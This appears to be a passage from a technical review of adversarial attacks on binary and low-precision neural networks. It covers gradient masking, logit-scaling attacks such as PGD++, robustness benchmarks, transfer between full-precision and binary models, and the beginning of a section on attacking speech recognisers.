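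Galloway and colleagues also used a stronger attack, designed by Carlini and Wagner for image classifiers. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the change to an image, and an optimiser looks for the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that makes the network choose a particular wrong class. After 100 iterations, nearly every full-precision network had zero accuracy, and the best reached 1.8%. The largest plain binary network still classified 22% of the images correctly, and 19% after 1,000 iterations. Another version, which picked the binary weights of one layer at random each time it processed an image, classified 71% correctly after 100 iterations and 38% after 1,000, but it misread about 8% of unaltered digits. The longest attacks took roughly a hundred times as long as training the networks.

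An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed, because the attacker could redraw a 3 as an 8. When such an attack fails, the search probably got stuck. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this failure as a sign of gradient masking, along with one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, larger perturbation limits that don't raise the success rate, and random guessing that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.

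Galloway and colleagues had warned that plain BNNs could give "a false notion of security", and they suspected two kinds of gradient masking. One comes from the logits, the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. In their plain BNN with 64 filters, the logits were about four times as large as in the other networks. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, had inflated logits in much the same way and made gradients vanish. The other comes from the jumps that binarisation introduces. In a toy network that learned the logical function AND, binarising one hidden layer gave the gradient sharp edges and peaks, and doubling the number of units left almost no usable gradient.

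They still thought part of the advantage was real, because they believed the binary network had learned a better boundary between the classes. Their black-box results on MNIST don't support this for plain BNNs. Adversarial examples made on a smooth surrogate model fooled plain BNNs more often than they fooled full-precision networks.

### Attacking a network that changes at random

The network with randomised weights had the best result. Galloway and colleagues explained that an iterative attack computes a gradient for one set of weights and takes a step, but must then work against a different set. A direction that helped at one step may not help at the next, so the attack makes little progress.

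The reply from Athalye and colleagues was to average before stepping. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ are $k$ random versions of the network, the attacker follows

$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta_i, x, y)$$

Averaging gradients across versions of the network tends to cancel directions that matter for only one version and keep those that most versions share. The closest case they tested was a defence called stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen neuron outputs to zero. Its designers had attacked it with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients at every step cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

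This was part of a study of nine defences presented at a leading conference in 2018. Seven depended on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and the seventh partially. Galloway and colleagues' randomised network wasn't among the nine, so they did not directly refute the 38% figure. But its randomness is of the same general kind, and an attacker who knows how the network draws its weights can average over the draws. The 38% is best read as the network's accuracy against an attack that didn't do this averaging.

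Athalye and colleagues also turned the straight-through estimator into a general attack, which runs the real model forwards, jumps included, and substitutes a smooth function only when computing the gradient backwards. They tried it on thermometer encoding, a defence that resembles binarisation. With ten levels, a pixel of brightness 0.66 becomes the string 1111110000, so the network receives only ones and zeros. The defence's designers had built their own attack on the strings, which left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50% with a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 1% with about half that budget.

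Using the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes worked much worse or not at all. This may partly explain why FGSM did so badly in the experiments by Khalil and colleagues, who ran it on a smoothed stand-in network.

### Why large scores hide the gradient

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) studied the problem of inflated logits on larger networks in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, which first circulated in 2020. They trained standard image architectures on CIFAR-10, some with binary weights only and others with binary weights and activations, and attacked them using PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The accuracy of full-precision networks fell to zero or nearly zero. A VGG-16 network with binary weights and activations had an accuracy of 78.01% under attack, close to its 89.69% on unaltered images.

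Several checks pointed to masking. Extra iterations didn't improve the attack. Adversarial examples made on a full-precision network fooled the BNNs more often than PGD run directly on them. On a ResNet-18 with binary weights, Square Attack, a search method that uses only the output scores, reduced accuracy to 0.41%, compared with 26.98% under PGD. One standard sign of masking was missing, because larger budgets did make PGD more successful. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this to PGD's random starting jump, which does more damage as the budget grows.

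Their diagnosis starts from the chain rule. The gradient that an attack follows is a product of two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \psi J, \qquad \psi = p - y$$

Here $p$ lists the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Their difference $\psi$ is the error signal. The Jacobian $J$ gives the rate at which each logit changes with each input value. If either $\psi$ or $J$ is zero, the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction in which to change the input.

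The error signal shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two classes whose logits differ by $g$, softmax gives the losing class a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

and both entries of $\psi$ have this size, one positive and one negative. Suppose a BNN gives the correct class a logit of 120 and the other class 0. The error is then about $8 \times 10^{-53}$. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, and multiplying by the Jacobian gives zero for every pixel. A very small value would have been enough for FGSM and PGD, which use only its sign, but an exact zero leaves the image as it was.

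The attacker can fix this by dividing the logits by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing by 40 turns 120 and 0 into 3 and 0. The first logit is still larger, so the prediction doesn't change, but the error is now $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 0.05. The attacker scales the logits only while computing gradients, then gives the finished adversarial example to the original network.

Binary networks are prone to large logits because their sums contain only +1s and -1s, whereas the weights of a full-precision network are mostly small fractions. A learned multiplier in each layer counteracts this during training. That would explain the bottom row of Galloway and colleagues' results, where the multiplier removed the apparent robustness even though the weights stayed binary.

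### Choosing the scale

Writing the scale as a multiplier $\beta$, so that dividing by 40 means $\beta = 0.025$, the gradient becomes

$$\psi(\beta)\,\beta J$$

A large $\beta$ makes the error signal vanish. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probabilities become equal and the error signal is at its largest, but its product with $\beta$ goes to zero. Gupta and Ajanthan offer two ways to find a value in between, and call the resulting attacks FGSM++ and PGD++.

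Network Jacobian scaling looks at the singular values of $J$, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks a signal in different directions. If they are close to 1, an error signal can travel back to the pixels at roughly its original strength. The method therefore sets $\beta$ to 1 divided by their average, which it estimates from 100 test images. Since the error signal may still be too small, a second rule keeps the probability of the correct class at least $\rho$ below 1, with $\rho$ usually 0.01. For $d$ classes and a gap of $\gamma$ between the highest and lowest logits, this requires

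$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

In the two-class example, with a gap of 120, the limit is about 0.038, which means dividing the logits by at least 26.

Both rules mattered. In a ResNet-18 with binary weights, the average singular value was 35.3, compared with 8.1 in the full-precision version, so the first rule alone required dividing the logits by about 35. When the activations were binary too, the average was already 1.1, but the scaling still shrank the Jacobian about fivefold. Most of that reduction must have come from the limit on confidence.

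For each image, Hessian norm scaling tries 100 values of $\beta$ and keeps the one that gives the largest Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. When the Hessian's entries are large, the gradient changes noticeably with the pixels, and a signal can pass forwards through the network and back without dying out. In the two-class example, if the Jacobian stays constant near the image, the size of the Hessian is proportional to $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of either class. This peaks when the scaled gap is about 2.4, so the method would divide the logits by 50.

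Neither method takes long. Plain FGSM took about 0.015 seconds per image, the Jacobian version 0.016 and the Hessian version 0.093. Jacobian scaling requires choosing $\rho$, though values from 0.00001 to 0.2 gave almost the same results on networks without adversarial training.

More seriously, one number can only rescale the Jacobian, so if the Jacobian is zero in some direction, it stays zero. The argument for Hessian scaling also assumes a network without random or non-differentiable parts, which rules out the sign function. With binary activations, both methods rely on the straight-through estimator's Jacobian, and scaling won't correct that estimate if it points the wrong way. Gupta and Ajanthan acknowledge the problem of zero directions but say that it didn't arise in practice.

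### Results after the correction

With the same budget and number of steps, the scaled attack removed nearly all the accuracy that PGD had left on CIFAR-10. The last column uses Jacobian scaling, and Hessian scaling gave almost identical figures.

| Network | Binary parts | PGD | PGD, 20 random starts | PGD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
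| ResNet-18 | Weights and activations | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | Weights and activations | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

The comparison is well controlled because only the attacker's gradient changes, while the network, the images and the budget stay the same. It shows that adversarial examples already existed for almost every image, although twenty random starts didn't find them all and changing the step size didn't bring accuracy to zero.

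PGD's failure varied greatly between architectures. On a ResNet-50 with binary weights and activations, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 0.49%. Binary activations therefore don't always defeat a gradient attack that uses the straight-through estimator, and high accuracy under PGD depends as much on the particular trained network as on whether it is binary. The correction was less effective in some settings. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a ResNet-50 with binary weights kept an accuracy of between 2% and 3%. One-step FGSM++ reduced the fully binary VGG-16's accuracy from 79.92% to only about 15%.

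Gradients of exactly zero are probably only part of the explanation. Gupta and Ajanthan measured the gradients of 500 correctly classified images. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the result is consistent with about a fifth of the images having a gradient of zero at every pixel, which fits the diagnosis. The version with binary activations had practically no zeros even before scaling, yet scaling still lowered its accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%. PGD ignores the size of the gradient, so scaling must have changed the gradient's direction.

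With more than two classes, scaling the logits can change the direction of the attack. If the logits are 120, 40 and 0, the error for the second class is $e^{40}$ times the error for the third before scaling, so the attack in effect pushes towards the second class alone. After division by 40, the ratio is $e$, about 2.7, and the attack pushes towards both. This gives it more ways to succeed, although on some networks it could also weaken the attack by splitting its effort.

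The direction does matter in the other experiments. A fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 made PGD weaker against adversarially trained networks (networks trained on adversarial examples). The accuracy of a full-precision ResNet-18 under attack rose from 48.73% to 61.27%. The wrong scale can therefore make a network look more robust than it did under the original attack.

Another remedy is to use a loss that avoids softmax. The difference of logits ratio (DLR), proposed by other researchers, compares the logits directly and doesn't saturate when the network is confident. PGD with this loss also reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0%, but reduced that of the fully binary one only to 4.57%. This supports the explanation that the error signal saturates in networks with binary weights, and suggests that binary activations cause some further difficulty.

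Gupta and Ajanthan also compared their attack with IProp, the layer-by-layer integer search by Khalil and colleagues. They ran both on an MNIST network with binary weights and activations, five hidden layers of 100 units and 95% accuracy. PGD++ with Jacobian scaling changed the prediction more often than IProp at every budget they tried. IProp's earlier advantage over FGSM therefore came largely from FGSM's poor gradients, and didn't show that binary networks need combinatorial search. The comparison included no exact search, so PGD++ may have missed some adversarial examples.

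The correction made little difference on adversarially trained networks. It lowered the accuracy under attack of a full-precision ResNet-18 from 48.73% to 47.17%, and that of a comparable network with binary weights from 41.34% to 40.67%. DeepFool and the Brendel and Bethge attack, two much slower methods, left similar accuracies. When several different attacks stop at about the same level, the remaining robustness is more likely to be real, though only verification could prove it. The binary network was less robust than the full-precision one, so binarisation brought no advantage when both were adversarially trained.

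Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in BNNs for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. Fully binary networks perform poorly on ImageNet, so designers usually keep the first and last layers in floating point and add scaling factors to the layers between. With a floating-point last layer, the logits are no longer just counts of +1s and -1s. Masking is therefore mainly a problem of networks that are binary throughout, and Zhao and colleagues list Gupta and Ajanthan's paper as a study of fully binary networks. The deployed BNNs that most resemble the ImageNet designs probably give an attacker useful gradients from the start.

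### Stand-in slopes and other low-precision models

Scaling the logits repairs the error signal, but the attacker must still choose a slope to replace the true gradient of a neuron whose output jumps. Researchers have studied this choice most closely in spiking neural networks, whose neurons send either a spike or nothing at each of several time steps. Their weights are usually full-precision, so they are not BNNs, but their activations are binary and their true gradients are just as useless. *Attacking the Spike* (2022), an early comparison of seven stand-in slopes, found that white-box success varied greatly with the slope the attacker chose.

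Lun and colleagues (2025) explain the trade-off in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*. A sharp slope is non-zero only very close to the neuron's threshold, so most gradients disappear. A flat slope lets gradients through from neurons that are far from switching, and those gradients no longer indicate how the loss will change. The attacker can't look up the right slope, because a deployed network contains its weights but not the slope used to train it.

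Their solution is to fit the slope to the network. They use a bell curve whose width matches the spread of the neurons' internal values, with its peak moved slightly above the threshold. On one spiking ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the success of FGSM depended heavily on this choice:

| Slope used by the attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Narrow rectangle | 27.20% |
| The rectangle used in training | 52.36% |
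| Wide rectangle | 64.13% |
| Fitted bell curve | 79.56% |

Every row uses the same network and budget, so anyone who tried only the narrow rectangle would have concluded that the network was fairly robust. The slope used in training was far from the best, since developers choose it to adjust weights and not to alter images. With PGD, the choice of slope mattered much less on this network, and the training slope already reached 99.81%. But on a spiking transformer for ImageNet, PGD succeeded on 2.84% of images with one earlier method and on all of them with the fitted curve. Lun and colleagues didn't test BNNs, but their approach should carry over in principle, because a BNN's neurons also have a spread of sums around a threshold.

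Full-precision networks can also produce saturated scores. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked full-precision networks that classify ballot bubbles as marked or blank. The task is so easy that the networks assigned nearly all the probability to one class. On a ResNet-20, PGD's first gradient was exactly zero for all 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles tested, while a simple linear classifier had no zero gradients. Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to rounding in the softmax, which had produced probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, and restored the gradient with a two-class version of the DLR loss.

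The zeros became rarer when the ResNet-20 had also trained on ambiguous marks, affecting the first step for 23 of the marked bubbles and 156 of the blank ones. This fits the idea that confidence causes them. The plain BNNs of Galloway and colleagues also masked gradients, although they were built to save memory, contrary to Mahmood and colleagues' belief that every earlier case had come from an attempt at defence.

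*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested networks with 2-bit and 4-bit values, slightly more precise than binary ones. They kept more accuracy than 32-bit networks under gradient attacks with small budgets, but lost it faster as the budgets grew. The paper interprets this as real protection against small changes. Masking could produce a similar curve, though, and accuracy figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Adversarial patches, which cover one area of the image with a conspicuous pattern, lost little of their effect at low precision. The researchers made the patches on a 32-bit model, so poor gradients in the low-bit networks couldn't have interfered, but a patch is also a much larger change than a small adjustment to every pixel.

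Moderate compression does not seem to cause this ambiguity. *AERIAL* (2026) attacked networks that decode electrical signals from the brain. Several pruned and low-precision versions of one architecture stayed within one percentage point of the original's normal accuracy, and PGD reduced them all to between 22% and 24% accuracy. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on small devices, warns of a "false sense of security" only for heavily quantised networks.

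Rounding a model's inputs does, however, give it some real resistance to small changes. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the model records only whether it exceeds 0.5, an attacker who can change the brightness by at most 0.3 can't change what the model records. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) studies models of this type, which store their knowledge in lookup tables and have no gradient. The attacks therefore used gradients from an ordinary network trained as a surrogate. PGD fooled the surrogate on about 94% of the images. Of the examples that fooled the surrogate, only 4.18% also fooled the lookup-table model when it recorded one bit per pixel, and 30.80% did when it recorded six. More bits mean more thresholds, so a small change is more likely to cross one. But the surrogate's gradient contains no information about where those thresholds lie,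 and an attack that aimed for them directly might do considerably better than 4%.

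## Benchmarks of binary networks and transfer to and from full-precision models

Gupta and Ajanthan examined a few BNNs in detail. A benchmark runs the same attacks on many networks, which helps show whether a finding depends on one design. ARBiBench, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2023, compares a full-precision ResNet-18 with seven binary versions of it. These versions use the original method of Courbariaux and colleagues, XNOR-Net, and five later methods (DoReFa, Bi-Real Net, XNOR-Net++, ReActNet and ReCU) that refine the scaling factors, the thresholds or the stand-in slopes.

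Each network was tested against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Nine attack the network directly. Four of these use its gradients, three use its output scores and two use only its final label. Researchers designed these nine attacks for full-precision networks, so running them here tests method transfer. The tenth attack tests example transfer by preparing images on one network and trying them on the others.

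### A ranking that reversed

The BNNs were less accurate to begin with. They classified 90–92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94% for the full-precision network, and 54–60% of ImageNet images, compared with 69%. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide a network's accuracy under attack by its normal accuracy. A network that gets 60% of images right normally and 30% under attack scores 50%. Averaging over attacks of one type gives these results:

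| Type of attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, seven BNNs | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, seven BNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 32.16% | 6.08–20.77% | 14.22% | 27.09–50.54% |
| Score-based | 27.92% | 24.05–32.56% | 10.89% | 19.50–21.73% |
| Decision-based | 50.73% | 73.30–78.08% | 64.38% | 73.11–77.62% |

Under white-box attack, every BNN did worse than the full-precision network on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet. Dividing by normal accuracy didn't cause this reversal, since without it the BNNs still average between 15% and 27% on ImageNet, while the full-precision network averages 10%.

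The two datasets had very different budgets, however. On CIFAR-10 the per-pixel limit was 0.03, or nearly 8 brightness levels. For the white-box attacks on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.003 and a table caption gives 0.03. The text must be right, because it says that a budget of 0.03 reduced every BNN to zero accuracy, whereas the table lists accuracies of up to 26% under PGD. A budget of 0.003 is about three-quarters of one brightness level, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. So the BNNs' advantage on ImageNet is against extremely small changes, and it disappears at the usual budget. This agrees with Gupta and Ajanthan, who found that ordinary gradient attacks succeed completely on ImageNet BNNs.

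The budget can't explain everything, because on CIFAR-10 the full-precision network was ahead at nearly every budget that Zhao and colleagues tried. They looked for other causes by building ImageNet-10, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad categories such as fish, spiders and dogs, with as many images as CIFAR-10. They then trained the original BNN and the full-precision network on it and attacked both with PGD:

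- With 6,000 images per category, as in CIFAR-10, the full-precision network was more robust. As the number fell to 1,200, which is close to ImageNet's, the BNN overtook it.
- Shrinking the images from 224 to 128 or 32 pixels a side never put the BNN ahead.
- Cutting both networks to a quarter of their width nearly closed the gap, and at an eighth the BNN was more robust.

The width test is a proxy for increasing the number of categories. Zhao and colleagues couldn't assemble hundreds of categories with 6,000 images each, so they made the networks too small for ten, reasoning that a ResNet-18 is similarly too small for ImageNet's thousand. These controlled comparisons make the amount of data a plausible cause. But they cover only one binarisation method and one attack, and using smaller networks or less data also changes how confident a network is, which affects how well PGD works on it.

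### What ordinary PGD leaves open

ARBiBench used standard FGSM and PGD, without the corrected scaling that removes gradient masking, so all its white-box scores are upper limits on robustness.

In ARBiBench's CIFAR-10 tests, the full-precision network kept 7.87% of its accuracy under PGD, while the BNNs kept between 0% and 4.64%. At almost the same budget, Gupta and Ajanthan's PGD left a full-precision ResNet-18 with no accuracy. The full-precision network's lead may therefore mean only that ARBiBench's PGD stopped too soon. The 7.87% figure is also uncertain, since another table in the ARBiBench paper gives 12.79%.

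On ImageNet, the original BNN kept 26.33% of its accuracy under PGD, while the other six networks kept between 5.72% and 13.08%. The original design lacks the scaling factors that XNOR-Net and several later methods add, and in Galloway and colleagues' experiments, adding a similar multiplier removed the apparent robustness. Gradient masking may therefore account for part of the 26%. Repeating the test with rescaled logits would show how much.

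Zhao and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on adversarial examples. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the BNN then kept 68.01% of its accuracy and the full-precision network kept 52.80%. Gupta and Ajanthan's adversarially trained networks ranked in the opposite order, but their study reports plain accuracy rather than the share kept, and only the weights of their networks were binary. The share kept also rises if training lowers a network's normal accuracy, as adversarial training often does. Zhao and colleagues' query results, in the same table, are unusable because the row for one attack on the BNN is identical to the row for a different attack on the full-precision network.

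### Attacks that only query the network

The paper's results are more mixed than its conclusion that BNNs are consistently more robust to black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, five of the seven BNNs scored below the full-precision network against score-based attacks. On ImageNet, all seven scored above it, but mostly because of their results against SPSA, which estimates a gradient from random changes to the image. Under the other two score-based attacks, no network kept more than about a tenth of its accuracy.

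The BNNs' large lead against decision-based attacks comes mainly from the Evolutionary attack, which mutates an image and keeps the changes that help. On CIFAR-10, this attack left the full-precision network with 37.79% of its accuracy and the BNNs with about 80%. Its results on ImageNet were similar. Against the Boundary attack, which takes random steps along the border between two classes, the BNNs had a modest lead on CIFAR-10, but the full-precision network led on ImageNet, at 79.31% against 67–72%.

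Zhao and colleagues explain the BNNs' results with heat maps of the pixels that most influence each prediction. On ImageNet, the influential areas were smaller and more concentrated in BNNs. An attacker with the gradient can find them at once, but one limited to 5,000 or 10,000 queries may miss them. This explanation fits some of the evidence poorly. The heat maps differed less on CIFAR-10, yet the gap under the Evolutionary attack was wider there, and the Boundary result on ImageNet is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

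Binary activations offer another explanation. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, tested a query attack called ZOO, which estimates the slope for one pixel at a time. It raises the pixel's value by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two results:

$$\frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

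Here $g$ is the attacker's objective and $e_i$ selects pixel $i$. If neither change pushes a neuron across its threshold, the estimate is zero. If one does, the estimate can be very large. ZOO left a CIFAR-10 network with binary weights and activations at 56% accuracy, but cut both the full-precision network and one with only binary weights to 0%. The Carlini and Wagner attack, using the straight-through estimator, reduced the fully binary network to 11%, so adversarial examples were common and ZOO had failed to find them. Flat outputs can distort gradients estimated from queries as well as gradients computed directly. ARBiBench didn't use ZOO, but the same problem could have weakened SPSA. In tests by Bernhard and colleagues, SPSA left the fully binary network at 16% accuracy and the full-precision one at 0%.

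### Reusing examples between binary and full-precision networks

ARBiBench tested transfer with SI-NI-FGSM, an iterative form of FGSM that adds momentum and combines gradients from dimmed copies of the image, so that the examples depend less on the particular surrogate. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, examples made on one BNN worked well on the others and also did severe damage to the full-precision network, but examples made on the full-precision network had little effect on BNNs. On ImageNet, examples again transferred well among BNNs, but poorly between BNNs and full-precision networks. Zhao and colleagues infer that different BNNs learn similar features, which differ from those of a full-precision network.

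Galloway and colleagues had found BNNs easier to fool from outside. Their attacker knew neither the weights nor the training data, and trained a surrogate to imitate the target. Starting with 150 images labelled by the target, the attacker altered them in the directions that most changed the surrogate's output, asked the target to label the new images too, and trained again, for six rounds. The surrogate was a small full-precision network with 200 hidden units. The attacker then ran FGSM on it with a budget of 0.3 and gave the altered digits to the target. For the networks with 256 filters, accuracy on MNIST compares with the earlier white-box results as follows:

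| Target network | FGSM on the target itself | FGSM on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision | 17% | 73% |
| Plain binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with learned multiplier | 16% | 54% |

For the plain BNN, the attacker did better without access to the weights, a clear sign of gradient masking. Masking doesn't explain the bottom row as easily, because direct FGSM worked as well on that network as on the full-precision one. The surrogate's examples still fooled it more often than they fooled the full-precision network, so binary networks do seem more exposed to this attack on MNIST. The difference didn't carry over to CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to 22–23% for full-precision networks and 20–21% for binary ones with the multiplier. It also nearly vanished on MNIST after PGD training, when both kinds kept an accuracy of about 95–97%.

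Gupta and Ajanthan generated their transferred examples on a full-precision network with the same architecture as the BNN, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. These examples beat direct PGD on BNNs, which shows that the direct attack was weak. Even a mediocre surrogate could beat an attack that left one VGG-16 network with 78% accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the examples worked especially well or that a BNN is easier to fool than a full-precision network.

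Bernhard and colleagues tested transfer in both directions, keeping the architecture fixed and changing only the number of bits. Their attack was the basic iterative method, which resembles PGD without the random start, with a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy that remained, so lower figures mean more transfer:

| Network used to make the examples | Full-precision target | Binary weights only | Binary weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations |
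|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% |
| Full-precision | 7% | 28% | 64% | 32% |
| Binary weights only | 20% | 7% | 64% | 27% |
| Binary weights and activations | 88% | 88% | 66% | 86% |

Binary weights alone hardly hindered transfer, but binary activations hindered it both to and from full-precision networks. Examples made on the fully binary network lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by one percentage point, whereas in ARBiBench such examples reduced accuracy severely. The 2-bit network behaved much more like a full-precision network than a binary one, so transfer doesn't decline smoothly as bits are removed.

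### Why the transfer results conflict

Some of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Galloway and colleagues compared two targets, Gupta and Ajanthan compared two attacks on one target, and Zhao and colleagues compared directions of transfer. An example made on a full-precision network can work better against a BNN than direct PGD does, but worse than an example made on another BNN.

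ARBiBench and Bernhard and colleagues disagree even though both used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.03. The most likely reason is the quality of the attack on the surrogate. In ARBiBench, ordinary PGD fooled the BNNs on almost every image, so their gradients were useful. In the other study, the iterative attack left the fully binary network at 66% accuracy, no better than a single FGSM step. Most of the resulting images weren't adversarial even for the network they were made on, so they were unlikely to fool another. Attack quality can't be the only reason, though, because SPSA cut the same binary network to 16% and its examples still left the full-precision network at 81%. The networks also differed. ARBiBench used ResNets with about 91% accuracy, while Bernhard and colleagues used a plain stack of layers that reached 79% when fully binary. Attacking their binary network with rescaled logits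 and then testing the new examples on the full-precision one would help separate these causes.

Galloway and colleagues' MNIST result differs from ARBiBench's in dataset, surrogate and budget. They trained their surrogate on the target's outputs, so it may have copied some targets better than others. Their budget was also ten times larger, which matters for networks with thresholds. Suppose a neuron's sum is 0.5. A perturbation that lowers it to 0.2 weakens the signal in a full-precision network but leaves a binary neuron's output at +1. A larger perturbation that lowers it to -0.1 flips the binary neuron's output to -1. Adversarial examples from a full-precision surrogate could therefore have little effect on a BNN at a small budget but a great deal at a large one.

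Bernhard and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the loss of small changes, which they call "quantization shift", and to gradient misalignment. They measure misalignment by the cosine similarity between two networks' gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 0 between networks with different bit-widths, and closest when one was fully binary. *David and Goliath* (2024), a study of networks for small devices, reports an average similarity of 0 between 32-bit networks and 16-bit or 8-bit versions on two of three datasets. It also finds that transfer depends heavily on the combination of attack and model.

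A low cosine doesn't rule out transfer. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, measured average cosines of about 0.12 between surrogates and targets on ImageNet, yet many of their examples transferred. Two random directions in a space with more than 100,000 input values typically have a cosine below 0.003, so 0.12 is substantial agreement. Small agreements, like small changes to the input, add up over that many values.

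### Choosing a low-bit surrogate

Most of these experiments kept one architecture and changed the bits, but an attacker usually knows neither. Yang and colleagues varied both, using ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and an iterative attack with momentum. The figures are success rates against a ResNet-18:

| Surrogate | 32-bit target | 2-bit target |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 100.0% | 85.4% |
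| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 89.7% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 91.9% | 95.3% |

When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, a mismatch in bit width reduced transfer. From ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, attacks transferred better from the 2-bit surrogate than from the 32-bit one, whether the target was 2-bit or 32-bit. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, the 2-bit surrogate did better on the 2-bit target (89.2% against 78.2%) but slightly worse on the 32-bit target (80.8% against 83.3%). The benefit of a low-bit surrogate is therefore clearest against low-bit targets.

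Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a 2-bit surrogate so that its activations alternated between 2-bit and full-precision values, and alternated them in the same way while making the examples. A perturbation has to work in both modes, so it is less likely to depend on one set of thresholds. They tried this on CIFAR-10 targets that included 1-bit networks, with a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-20 surrogate:

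| Target | Ordinary PGD | PGD with the altered surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, 8-bit | 35.98% | 53.14% |
| Network-in-Network, 1-bit | 47.86% | 73.96% |
| AlexNet, 8-bit | 58.78% | 81.56% |
| AlexNet, 1-bit | 47.03% | 73.87% |

The 1-bit version was easier to fool than the 8-bit one in the first architecture and harder in the second, so binarising the target had no consistent effect. Changing the surrogate made a larger difference, raising success against the 1-bit networks by about 26 percentage points with the same targets and budget. A low transfer rate from one surrogate is therefore weak evidence that a BNN is safe from transferred examples.

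Reducing the bits in the input is separate from binarising the network. *TREND* (2020) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images stored with between 1 and 8 bits per colour channel. Models that received only 1 or 2 bits per channel were hard to fool with transferred examples, and transfer was highly asymmetric. Most BNNs lack this protection because their first layer receives ordinary 8-bit pixels.

The 2026 survey *Securing LLMs in the Wild* claims that adversarial examples from a full-precision surrogate often succeed more against quantised targets than against full-precision ones. The survey concerns language models, and the image experiments don't support its claim as a general rule. In Yang and colleagues' tests, examples from the 32-bit ResNet-34 fooled the 32-bit ResNet-18 more often than the 2-bit one. In Bernhard and colleagues' tests, networks with binary activations avoided most of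 the damage that full-precision examples did to other networks. Galloway and colleagues' MNIST experiments come closest to supporting the claim, but they used a much larger budget and a surrogate trained on the target's answers.

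## Full-access attacks on speech recognisers and listening tests

Unlike a fully binary network, a speech recogniser usually gives a white-box attacker a useful gradient from the output back to the waveform. However, the output is a whole sentence, and CTC maps many frame labellings to the same sentence, so the attacker has to work out which sounds should become which letters. The limit on the change is also harder to state, because it depends on what people can hear, which the size of the change predicts poorly.

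### Houdini and the error rate

An untargeted attacker wants to maximise the word error rate but can't do so by following its gradient, because the rate changes in jumps, like the output of a binary neuron. A slight change to the waveform usually leaves the transcript as it was, and a larger one swaps a word. The attacker can increase the training loss instead, but making the correct transcript less probable doesn't necessarily produce many wrong words.

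Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a smooth loss that contains the error rate. Let $y$ be the correct transcript, $\hat y$ the one the recogniser would output, $g(x, y)$ the score it gives a transcript, and $\ell(\hat y, y)$ the error rate. The loss is

$$\bar\ell_H = \Pr_{\gamma \sim N(0,1)}\left[g(x,y) - g(x,\hat y) < \gamma\right] \cdot \ell(\hat y, y)$$

where $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard bell curve. Suppose $\hat y$ gets half the words wrong. If the two transcripts have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. If $\hat y$ leads by 2, the probability is about 0.98 and the loss is 0.49. The loss never exceeds the true error rate, approaches it as the lead grows, and has a gradient because the scores change smoothly.

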